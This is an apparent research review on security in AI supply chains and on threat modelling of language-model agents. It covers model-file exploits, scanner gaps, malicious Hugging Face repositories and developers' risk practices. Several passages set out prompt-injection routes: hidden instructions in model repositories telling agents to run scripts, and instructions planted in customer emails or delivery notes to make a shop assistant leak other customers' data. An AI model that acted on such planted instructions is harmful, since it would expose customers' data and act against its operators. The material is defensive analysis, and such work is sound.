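JSON holds no executable code, but it can name functions for the framework to call. Its safety therefore depends on how well the framework checks those names.

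The maintainers fixed all six flaws, though Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, at first declined to act on the one in the older format. It told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode "as a security boundary" and that "models are code." The Keras team fixed the flaw anyway. Developers who see only the word "safe" can hardly be expected to know what a feature guarantees if the people who look after it disagree.

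A fix also helps only those who install it. In the three weeks after Keras released the first of these fixes in March 2025, a version from 2023 had 1.1 million downloads. Automated systems probably made many of these downloads, so the figure doesn't show how many developers remained exposed.

### What a "Safe" label covers

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission, to see whether its scanners would catch them. They did this several weeks after the flaws became public and did not try to disguise the files. Some of the Keras models they uploaded for comparison contained a Lambda layer, which holds a custom function.

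| Uploaded model | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|
| Keras attack that names a system command as a layer | Unsafe |
| Keras attack that turns safe mode off | None, because one scanner never finished |
| Keras attack in the older format | Unsafe |
| Two Skops attacks that use mismatched names | Safe |
| Skops attack that uses the pickle-based tool | Unsafe |
| Two harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer | Unsafe |
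| Two harmless Keras models without a Lambda layer | Safe |

The two Skops attacks passed because none of the scanners supported the format. "Not checked" would have been a more accurate label, especially since Hugging Face itself introduced Skops. An attacker could probably succeed more often by uploading variants until one was labelled "Safe".

Developers may also learn to ignore scanner warnings if most are false alarms. Digregorio and colleagues cite a report that Protect AI, one of the companies that scan models for Hugging Face, had found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models by April 2025. They also cite research that found 91 malicious models over three months of monitoring. The two counts used different methods, but they suggest that most warnings don't indicate malware.

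Investigating a warning can take a lot of work. After Hugging Face's scanner flagged a popular flair model, Kellas and colleagues reviewed the model's operations by hand and read flair's source code before judging the model harmless. A developer with a deadline is unlikely to do the same.

### How a setting changed practitioners' sense of safety

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners. They recruited them through social media and direct contact without revealing that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity.

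Participants saw four short Python scripts, each loading a shared model. They rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| Script | Average comfort | Participants worried that the model could run arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
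| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

The researchers compared each person's two ratings for a framework with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the increases with the decreases. The increase was large for Keras (*p* = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹, effect size 0.87) and moderate for PyTorch (*p* = 0.0054, effect size 0.42). Neither increase is likely to be due to chance. Of the 53, 39 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face.

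Digregorio and colleagues conclude that security wording creates misplaced trust. Their survey only partly supports this, because it never showed participants the same Keras protection under a neutral name. Safe mode does block some attacks, so participants had good reason to feel more comfortable with it on. Those who noticed that two scripts differed only in a setting called "safe" could also have guessed which one they were expected to rate higher.

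Both `safe_mode=False` in Keras and `weights_only=False` in PyTorch can let a model run any code, but 83 percent of participants worried about this with Keras and only 53 percent with PyTorch. Seeing "safe" next to "False" may have alerted participants to the danger. If so, giving safe mode a more modest name could make people who leave it on less overconfident, but it could also make others less wary of turning it off.

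The better evidence of overconfidence is that 40 of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity did not worry about code execution with safe mode on. Their mistake was understandable. Before this research, the public register of software flaws had no entry for safe mode, so even developers who checked it would have found no reason for doubt.

The sample was small and self-selected, and Digregorio and colleagues call the results indicative. People also may not act according to how comfortable they feel. They may trust a setting but still load the model on an isolated machine, or distrust it but load the model anyway because the project needs it.

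### What developers publish and install

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted about 46,000 repositories with custom loading code on five model-sharing platforms. Most were on Hugging Face, where they made up 1.7 percent of all models. The count may be too high because it included any repository containing a file with one of several names, one of which is standard in ordinary Python packages.

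Automated tools found many weaknesses in this code, but most were minor. One tool flagged 7.7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories, and four fifths of its findings concerned error handling. A search for malware patterns mostly matched harmless features, such as file types, and found no clear evidence of malware.

A typical repository with custom code is therefore probably harmless. The larger risk is that `trust_remote_code=True` permits whatever code the repository contains when the developer loads it. If the developer hasn't pinned a version, the author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, can later change the code that runs. None of the five platforms ran custom code in a fully isolated environment. OpenMMLab had its maintainers review contributions, and PyTorch Hub asked users to confirm that they trusted a repository.

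Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about these permissions. Some developers thought the setting only let the library read a model's metadata, when it actually lets the model's code run. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version. Some refused to enable it, and some copied and edited a model's files to avoid it. The search terms excluded developers who had never noticed the setting, so the posts don't measure how common these misunderstandings are.

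Models also depend on ordinary software packages. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, studied the code repositories of 52 open language models. Thirty-three listed the packages they needed (a table in the paper gives 30), and 25 of these lists allowed at least one package version with a known security flaw. Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted a change that fixed a security flaw.

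The figure of 25 in 33 overstates the danger. A list that allows "version 4 or later" counts as vulnerable if any version in that range has a flaw, although the installer will normally choose the newest. Exact version numbers are stronger evidence, and 19.8 percent of them were vulnerable. Researchers often fix exact versions so that others can reproduce their results, but this also preserves old flaws. Liu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the flaws in these projects.

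Some flaws matter a great deal to people who load models. Liu and colleagues mention one in PyTorch, made public in 2025, that let a malicious weights file run code through a loading method that had seemed safe. Checking for known flaws would still miss a package that attackers had just tampered with, as they did with LiteLLM, a library that connects software to language models.

Machine-learning developers may be no more careless than other developers. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, used a language model to help analyse discussions in 50 leading machine-learning projects on GitHub. They found that awareness of supply-chain security was similar to that in other software projects. But developers with ordinary software habits may still fail to treat a downloaded model as a program.

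### Popular models and delayed attacks

Developers who can't inspect a model may look at how many others have downloaded it. In May 2026, attackers exploited this with a copy of Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released the month before. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that identified it as malicious, considered the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports. The copy's instructions told users to run a script that installed password-stealing software, so a safer file format would not have protected anyone who followed them.

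iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that a security researcher scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and, in November 2026, found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. The discovery shows that such attacks may be rare but can avoid the usual checks. The scan could only find the kinds of attack it looked for, so the true number may be higher.

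In two of the five repositories, the attackers had hidden a Windows program at the end of the model file, in a part that the software running the model does not read. They had also changed the chat template, the text that frames each request to the model, so that every answer began with a command. Loading the model was harmless, but a user who ran the command installed the program. In the other three repositories, whoever supplied the model had used prompt injection, hiding instructions that told AI agents to download and run a script.

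The Hong Kong journalist 黃 (2026) adds in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the attackers first published clean models and changed the templates only after people had begun to use them. A developer who checked a model on the day it was published would have found nothing malicious. SafeTensors would not have prevented the change either, because models in that format also use separate template files.

### How companies choose suppliers

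Companies often choose models through contracts and approval procedures instead of technical inspection. The evidence comes from two summits on software supply chains, which a group of American researchers held for practitioners from companies with an interest in security. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting of 18 people from 17 organisations, and *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) covers a later one with 10 people from eight. The speakers at both meetings were kept anonymous, and the reports usually don't state how many people held a view.

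At the March 2025 meeting, some participants could use only models that their organisation had approved. Participants described paying for popular models so that the supplier would deal with vulnerabilities and licences. They also thought popular models were less likely to have vulnerabilities than new ones from Hugging Face. That may be true of an established company's product, but the fake Privacy Filter shows that a model ranked highly on a hub is not necessarily secure. Some participants worried that a supplier might train on their data and leak it, so some organisations ran their own models.

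In September, participants said they found it hard to decide which models and suppliers to trust. They relied on company agreements and internal checks, and considered where the supplier kept data, whether it followed the applicable rules and whether their own lawyers approved. These are sensible ways to assess confidentiality, but they show little about whether an attacker can manipulate the model.

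Ordinary software packages received even less scrutiny before use. Developers chose most packages, and security teams usually stepped in only when an automated tool flagged a problem with one already in use. The tools produced so many alerts that participants struggled to decide which ones mattered. Participants wanted large platforms such as Google or GitHub to publish sets of expert-vetted packages, which would especially help smaller companies.

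### What the supplier can and cannot take over

Developers have strong reasons to rely on suppliers. A small company could not have found the flaws in Skops, and having every customer repeat the same inspection would be wasteful. A fix in Keras protects everyone who updates. A large hub can also compare millions of uploads and remove a malicious model before most developers have heard of it.

The customers who most need this expertise are the least able to judge what an assurance covers. A file may be labelled "Safe" even though no scanner understood it. Hugging Face's verified badge confirms which organisation owns an account, not that anyone has audited its models. Developers are therefore right to use a supplier's checks, but they should not assume that those checks cover every risk. A vetted set of packages would have the same limitation unless its publisher stated what the experts had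 examined and when.

Who should act also depends on who controls the relevant part of the system:

| Risk | What the supplier can do | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a downloaded model | Scan uploads and offer restricted formats and loaders | Check the source, fix the version and load the model in isolation |
| Known flaw in a framework or package | Publish a corrected version | Install it |
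| Leak of data sent to a hosted model | Secure its servers and keep to agreed limits on storage and training | Decide what to send and negotiate the limits |
| Prompt injection | Make the model harder to manipulate | Restrict what the model can read and do |

Customers are perhaps most likely to misjudge their share of the security work when the threat is prompt injection. Some independent developers in Zhang's interviews added no controls of their own because they assumed that reputable services were secure. A participant in the March summit warned companies against this, saying that "prompt injection is *your* problem." The participant added that a person needs a badge to enter the building while the language model "gets access to everything." A supplier can agree by contract to pay for some kinds of damage, but it doesn't know which of the customer's files are confidential or which actions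 need a manager's approval.

Participants at the September summit said some companies have begun to block or tightly limit the connectors that agents use to reach internal systems, unless someone makes an exception.

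## Do developers anticipate misuse and accidental failure?

Developers seem to anticipate misuse and accidents less often than they think they should. In interviews, most said that anticipating them was important, but few did it routinely and many expected someone else to do it. A tool that suggests possible harms helped Google employees think of more harms within a single session, but nobody has shown that it leads to safer products.

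### Harm to people who are not customers

Misuse is harmful use of a system that is working as built. The attacks in earlier sections mostly threatened a company or its users, but misuse often harms people who are neither. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) mentions AI-generated phone calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice, for which the US communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom $1 million. The software that produced the voice presumably did what its developers intended. The people who answered the phone were not the developers' customers, so they could not cancel a subscription or report a bug.

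An accident may involve no attacker, so asking who would want a system to fail won't reveal, for example, that an email summariser sometimes drops the word "not" from a doctor's instructions. Harm can also occur when nobody is malicious and the system works correctly, as when students use an accurate summariser to avoid reading. Developers therefore have to imagine who might use the system, for what purpose, and who else this use could affect.

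Developers who build on other people's models seem to think more about bad output than about misuse. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) compared what developers said in interviews with a database of AI incidents. Interviewees said relatively little about misuse, although it made up a significant share of the incidents. The independent developers in Zhang's interviews also worried about harmful answers, which they often treated as a security problem. The comparison with the database may exaggerate how much developers overlook misuse, because they can regularly fix wrong answers that never become public incidents.

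For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Corbett and colleagues held focus groups with 30 technology workers, including ML engineers and product managers. Participants identified various risks from humanlike AI but had no settled understanding of them.

Few developers write such risks down when they publish a model. According to *RiskRAG* (2025), only about 64,000 of the 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 had a section on risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined what appear to be the same sections and found no substantive information in 85 percent of them. Together, the figures imply that only about 2 percent of all cards described a risk, and some of those descriptions were as vague as "makes mistakes".

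In an earlier set of cards, from 2022 or before, only 8 percent of the risk sections lacked substance. The change may reflect templates that insert the heading and leave the author to fill it in. A blank section is only weak evidence that a developer foresaw no risks, since many published models are probably experiments that their developers don't expect anyone to use.

### Researchers who react afterwards

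For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer-science researchers at ten North American universities about unintended consequences, which include misuse, accidents and welcome side effects. Half were professors, and the rest were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. All had built systems, and nine had released one to the public, though the paper's table of participants lists 11.

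All 20 participants said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had already experienced some from their own work, but none looked for them proactively. Ten said they spent too little time thinking about them, and four said they spent none. The unanimous agreement is weak evidence, because the invitation said the study aimed to help researchers anticipate consequences, and few people would tell such an interviewer that the subject doesn't matter. Participants' admissions that they did little are more credible, since they had no obvious reason to invent them.

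Most participants reacted only once they had something to test or publish. P20's team released a prototype demo, expecting little interest, and received over a million inputs from people trying to make it misbehave. The team spent nights fixing it and eventually issued a public disclaimer. P10 changed research topics after reading comments about a project on Reddit. In one of the exceptions, P13's supervisor rejected an idea at the outset because of its possible harmful uses.

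Participants often had reasons to think their own work needed no such scrutiny. P6 designed research to reduce a social problem, so saw little need to worry about negative consequences. But good intentions don't determine what other people will do with the results. P5 thought anyone who wanted to produce fake news at scale would have used a different model. This is a better argument because it concerns how much the research would help someone who wanted to misuse it, but it holds only as long as the alternatives remain better.

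Several participants relied on their university's institutional review board, which approves research on human subjects. These boards protect the people who take part in a study, and the US rules that govern them exclude consequences for society from their review. Some AI projects don't involve human subjects, so the boards don't review them.

Students also relied on their supervisors to spot dangers, while some senior researchers believed ethics courses had prepared the students to spot them. Each group could therefore leave the task to the other, much like the agent-building platform and its customers in Eykholt's tests.

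Participants lacked both knowledge and incentives, as they did with defences against attacks. They wanted guidelines and examples, and none had used existing brainstorming aids such as the Envisioning Cards. They also felt pressure to publish quickly. A better method would not remove that pressure or help when the sponsor wants the consequence. P5 had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us."

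### Looking for hazards before an accident

Safety engineers already have methods for anticipating accidents. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 practitioners from six companies whether two of these methods could work for machine learning.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) divides a system into its functions and asks how each could fail. The analysts score every failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. (The paper describes the detection scale in reverse, which would give priority to failures that are easy to detect.)

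System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines how the parts of a system control one another, because an accident can happen even when every part works. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies hazard analysis to an app in which a language model recommends walking trails, using information from another service. With some invented details, an STPA of such an app could go as follows:

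1. The analysts list the people affected and what they could lose. A walker could be injured, and so could a mountain rescuer who has never used the app.
2. They draw the control structure, meaning who directs what and what feedback comes back. The park authority closes trails, the information service reports the closures, the app recommends a trail and the walker sets off.
3. They ask when each action would be unsafe. It might be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time or to stop it too soon. Recommending a trail becomes dangerous when the trail closes.
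4. They work out how this could happen. The information service updates each morning, a storm closes a trail at noon, and the app recommends it at one o'clock.

Nothing malfunctioned in this example. The model repeated the information accurately, so testing the model alone would have missed the problem. The developers could check for closures before every recommendation. But the analysis doesn't cover the possibility that someone might report a false closure to keep a trail to himself, and the developers would need a threat model for that.

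Rismani's participants liked the structure both methods offered, but they thought FMEA gave too little guidance on how people interact with a system, and that STPA's diagrams could oversimplify social relationships. They also doubted whether either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. This is a serious difficulty for language models, because analysts can't list everyone affected by a use they don't know about. They can analyse a particular application, such as the trail app, but that leaves the work to whoever builds it.

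Uncertainty also makes FMEA's scores less useful. One participant said practitioners may not know whether a future harm is "10% likely, 90% likely". Suppose a failure scores 8 for severity and 5 for difficulty of detection. If its likelihood score could be anywhere from 1 to 9, the product of the three scores could range from 40 to 360, which would hardly help the team set priorities.

The interviews are weak evidence of whether developers would use these methods successfully. All 30 participants already worked on social and ethical risks, and only two were engineers. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, then discussed it for another ten. Participants also expected resistance within their companies, where product teams earned recognition for launching features. One product manager called the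 methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

Later work has adapted STPA to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) gives a guideline for using it in AI development. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that STPA could identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius also observed that the companies building the most advanced models had not described any structured hazard analysis in detail.

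### Leaving harm to the next developer

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants generally acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but often considered preventing it someone else's job. One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a buyer then uses to make gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, said the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

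Participants closer to the user did not always accept that responsibility. The technical lead at a company that built virtual-reality software for defence customers was glad that programme managers dealt with the users. This let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the others. Modularity is a useful way to organise programming, and makers of components can reasonably argue that those who deploy them are better placed to foresee harm. The developer of a general translation model can't anticipate every use, but a hospital that installs it knows that patients will rely on it. Requiring every developer to consider every possible harm might produce long checklists that nobody took seriously.

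But this argument justifies passing on only the risks that the next developer can recognise and address. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why those further along the chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential or not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only from combining components. For instance, a student in Widder's study who was building cancer-detection software didn't know enough about X-ray machines to understand the limitations of his data.

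The developer of a component can also sometimes make misuse harder. One participant's team supplied software for detecting whether an image contained a face, and removed tools that would have made it easy to turn the software into a system for identifying people. Others could still build such a system, but it would take more work. Unlike the maker of the pipe machine, this team could foresee a particular misuse and hinder it without giving up its product.

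Developers often use model documentation to pass responsibility for risks to later developers without giving them much useful information. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found that advice to later developers was the most common kind of risk mitigation in this documentation. About 30 percent of this advice was for them to carry out their own risk assessment, and much of it was too general to act on.

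Modularity can justify dividing the work, but it doesn't relieve component developers of all responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. On that basis, an engineer who builds a translation component for a hospital should test for the errors and biases he can measure and report the results. The hospital should decide whether the translations are good enough for its patients.

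Seeing the people affected can also change what developers do. One engineer in Widder's study watched a client's videos of garment workers working from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. She realised that the proposed "object tracking" system would record their breaks as time not working. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. A colleague who saw only the technical specification might not have objected.

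Widder and Nafus don't report how many participants held each view, and they recruited partly through existing contacts.

### Suggesting harms while developers write prompts

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool designed to make people consider harm while they are still designing an application. It works alongside the program in which someone writes a prompt, the instructions for a language model. The tool displays a warning symbol and news about related AI incidents, and uses a language model to suggest how the application might be used, who might be affected and how they might be harmed. Users can edit and extend these suggestions in a tree diagram.

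The researchers first consulted ten Google employees who wrote prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing them, but none of the six without that expertise did.

They then tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, divided into three groups of 14. Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser without help. Each group then used a different aid to consider harms from a system for detecting toxic text: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a document that combined Microsoft's questions about potential harm with a list of 20 categories of harm. Finally, participants listed possible harms from an article summariser, again without help.

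The Farsight group listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first (*p* = 0.0028), and the Farsight Lite group listed 3.00 more (*p* = 0.0003). The group given the document listed 0.14 fewer, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Farsight Lite, the simpler version, did at least as well as the full one, so the more elaborate features may not have caused the improvement.

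People who think of more harms do not necessarily think of more important ones. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, judged how likely and severe the harms were without knowing which aid participants had used. Average likelihood and severity did not change significantly. But the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With such inconsistent ratings, the study could easily have missed a real change in likelihood or severity.

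More encouragingly, participants changed how they approached the task. At first, most started from technical failures, such as an incorrect summary. After using any of the three aids, more of them started by considering who would use the system and why. Farsight and Farsight Lite also prompted more thought about deliberate misuse, for example by scammers, than the document did.

The experiment took place within a session of 60 or 90 minutes, so it can't show whether the effect lasts. Wang and colleagues also did not check whether the predicted harms occurred or whether participants changed their own products. Some participants suggested safeguards, such as letting people appeal when the toxic-text detector removed their posts, but Farsight was not designed to help with mitigation. One participant said that developers had few incentives to think about harms.

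Developers might also come to rely on the generated suggestions. *Privy* (2025) cites research suggesting that automation can reduce critical thinking, especially among junior practitioners. Farsight's participants improved even after the researchers took the tool away, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had used it only minutes before.

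## How is threat modelling of machine-learning systems done?

Teams usually model threats by drawing the system, listing what could go wrong, choosing responses and checking the result. These four steps follow four guiding questions that *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard* (Kaur, Powers and colleagues, 2025) attributes to experts in the field. Structured methods prescribe how to answer the questions, while developers working ad hoc deal with threats as they think of them.

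Suppose an online furniture shop wants an assistant that answers customers' emails with a language model hosted by another company. The assistant reads each email, searches the shop's customer and order records, and sends a reply.

### Drawing the system

The team draws the mailbox, the program that assembles the prompt, the model, the tool that searches the records and the tool that sends mail, with arrows showing the data that passes between them. It then marks the trust boundaries, where data arrives from a source that the receiving part shouldn't trust without checking. The mailbox is an obvious one, because anybody can write to it.

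The program that assembles the prompt is easier to overlook. It joins the shop's instructions, the customer's email and the search results into a single text for the model. Microsoft's February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, treats this assembly as a separate security boundary. It also advises teams to diagram the system as it operates, because design documents tend to simplify it.

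Customers wrote parts of the shop's records, which look trustworthy because they sit in its own database. Someone could order a cheap lamp and put an instruction to the assistant in the delivery note. The assistant would read it weeks later, when a message about the lamp made it look up the order. A diagram that labelled the whole database "trusted" would hide this route of attack.

Microsoft recommends deciding what to protect before thinking about attacks. Its list of assets includes intangible ones, such as users' trust in the answers and the integrity of an agent's actions. It also asks teams to name actions the system should never take. For example, the shop might decide that the assistant must never send one customer's details to anyone else, a rule specific enough to test.

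### Listing what could go wrong

STRIDE is a checklist that originated at Microsoft and is named after the initials of six kinds of threat. The team considers each kind for every part of the diagram.

| Threat | Meaning | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger forges a customer's address and asks where the sofa is going |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | A dishonest employee edits the assistant's standing instructions |
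| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | The shop can't establish why the assistant promised a refund, because it kept no copy of the prompt |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Someone sends thousands of long emails and uses up the month's budget for the model |
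| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A customer who may see only his own orders persuades the assistant to search everyone's |

STRIDE works for almost any software, but it doesn't explain how an attacker would carry out a threat. MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, lists techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as learning about the target or taking data out. The team could use it to turn "information disclosure" into a sequence of steps. The attacker sends ordinary questions to learn how the assistant replies, hides an instruction in the next email that makes the assistant search for other customers, and receives their details in the answer.

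Other threats arise because an agent can act. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) published a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. The list highlights attackers who redirect an agent's behaviour, misuse its tools or abuse its identity and privileges. The version in FINOS's AI governance framework, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, also includes "Memory & Context Poisoning", which fits the delivery note, and "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", which would cover a draft so plausible that an employee approves it unread.

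The ten categories overlap. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a 2026 OWASP report links prompt injection to six of them. A team that works through the list one entry at a time may therefore record the same weakness six times, and one change to the design may address several entries.

STRIDE and ATLAS are mainly about attackers. Microsoft's guidance also covers failures that involve no attacker, such as people trusting wrong answers or using a system in situations its developers never intended. If the assistant invents instructions for fixing a wardrobe to a wall, a customer may follow them because they came from the shop.

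### Deciding what to deal with first

A list of threats soon grows longer than a team can handle. Many teams rank threats by multiplying impact by likelihood, as in the failure analysis that Rismani's participants discussed. Microsoft argues that this doesn't work for systems used on a massive scale, because a low likelihood makes severe failures look negligible. It recommends setting priorities by impact and choosing the kind of response by likelihood. Staff can handle a severe failure that happens rarely, but frequent failures need automatic controls.

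Suppose the assistant confuses two customers with the same name once in every million emails. A shop that receives 2,000 emails a day would see this about once in 16 months, while a company that handles 100 million a day would see it 100 times daily. Multiplication would still work if the team counted expected failures per year instead of the chance per message, so Microsoft's objection is really to using the wrong likelihood. But neither figure helps against an attacker, because he can keep sending whatever wording works, as the spammer did with the filter.

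### Which abilities to give up

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security and coined the term "prompt injection", offers a design rule to help developers respond to it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against building a system that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, because an attacker can then use prompt injection to steal the data. He complains that developers often take the term to mean tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, and so ignore it as the model supplier's problem.

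Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this warning. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working unsupervised should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should require human approval for its actions or have some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third property. An assistant that could cancel orders would have property C even if it couldn't send mail, and an injected instruction could do damage without stealing anything. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the broader property because his rule covered only data theft.

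The shop's assistant has all three properties. The table compares five ways to change it, some of which remove a property while others only limit one.

| Design change | What it prevents | What the shop loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail only from known suppliers (removes A) | Instructions in strangers' emails | Customer service by email | An attacker takes over a supplier's account |
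| Give no access to records (removes B) | Theft of records | Answers to "where is my order?" | The assistant sends false promises or harmful links in the shop's name |
| Search only the sender's own orders (limits B) | Theft of other customers' records | Help with a gift that someone else ordered | An attacker forges or takes over a customer's address |
| Have an employee approve every reply (limits C) | Sending without supervision | Speed and staff time | The employee approves a bad reply |
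| Reduce each email to an order number and one of five topics before searching (limits A) | Injected sentences in the email reaching the part that searches | Answers to unusual questions | An attacker gives somebody else's order number |

Meta's own example is an assistant for a personal inbox, where one solution is to let the agent write only to trusted recipients, so that an attacker never receives the stolen data. This would not work for the shop, because the attacker may be the customer waiting for the reply. Limiting replies to the person who wrote in protects other customers only if the search is limited too.

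Ordinary code has to enforce that limit. It could take the customer number from a verified login and refuse access to any other customer's records, whatever the model requested. If the developers only told the model to search the sender's own orders, an attacker could override that instruction by writing text that enters the same prompt.

Removing B altogether leaves an agent that reads strangers' messages and can act on them. Meta's original diagram marked this combination as safe. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that such an agent can cause harm without any private data. The shop's assistant, for instance, might tell hundreds of customers to pay their invoices into a new bank account. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, and that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

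Having a person approve each reply keeps most of the assistant's abilities, but at 30 seconds a reply, checking 2,000 replies a day would take nearly 17 hours, the work of two full-time employees. The reviewer may also catch few problems. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a test that Anthropic, an AI company, published in August 2026. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the 1,053 paid participants refused it. Anthropic was using the result to promote an automatic check, which it said would have blocked 89 percent of the commands. The participants were approving a coding agent's commands, so employees who check letters to customers might do better or worse.

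Data can also leak through the screen on which employees read the drafts. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let an agent email its own user without approval. A message could contain an image stored on an attacker's website, and opening the message sent data to that site. The shop would therefore have to stop its drafts from loading outside images.

Suppliers have begun to offer similar choices. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make. This makes stolen data harder to send out, but doesn't stop injected instructions from reaching the model. OpenAI's head of security said that the mode reduces some functionality and isn't meant for everyone.

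Better models might eventually make such sacrifices unnecessary. Anthropic also commissioned an outside company to attack its coding agent with the automatic check switched on, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models. Even if those attempts had been a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about one in 240. That rate would be enough for an attacker who can email the shop all day to succeed. The test also did not involve an email assistant. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and continued to prefer agents without access to anything harmful.

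The most sensible design for the shop is probably to limit each search to the sender's own orders and send only unusual replies to an employee for review. Customers could still ask about their deliveries, and a successful injection would expose little that the attacker couldn't already see in their own account. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* acknowledges that such controls add complexity, delay and review work.

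### Checking the result

The team can test its rule about customers' details directly. It can create two fictional customers, hide instructions in an email and a delivery note from the first, and check whether the assistant reveals the second customer's address. It should repeat the test with different wording, since a model may ignore an instruction once and follow it the next time.

Microsoft also recommends recording prompts and actions so that the team can trace a bad reply to the text that caused it. The team needs to review the threat model whenever the system changes. If the shop later lets the assistant issue refunds, someone could steal money by falsely claiming that a table is broken, and limiting the search would no longer contain the damage.

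### How open-source projects do it

Few developers seem to work this methodically. Kaur and colleagues interviewed 25 open-source developers with a median of 11 years' experience on such projects. The interviewers at first asked how participants looked for threats, vulnerabilities or security issues, without using the term "threat modeling".

Almost all participants (22 to 24 of the 25, in the paper's terminology) worked ad hoc. Some kept an attacker in mind while they wrote code. Others relied on threats they had memorised, or applied standard defences without asking what they were for. The majority drew diagrams or wrote specifications of their systems, so they often did much of the work of threat modelling without calling it that. One participant had built STRIDE into a project, and another used attack trees, which divide an attacker's goal into the ways of reaching it.

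These results probably overstate how much threat modelling developers do, because the researchers concentrated on projects where security matters and excluded developers who had never considered threats. Even so, more than half of the participants did no threat modelling of any kind for at least one project.

Participants had practical reasons for avoiding structured methods. Most open-source contributors are volunteers, and P13 said there were "more fun things to build". Contributors came and went, which made it hard to gather everyone who understood the system. Documents went out of date as the code changed. Several participants thought a method would not help people who lacked security knowledge, and P6 had seen people use frameworks "to fool themselves into thinking they're secure because they checked off all the boxes".

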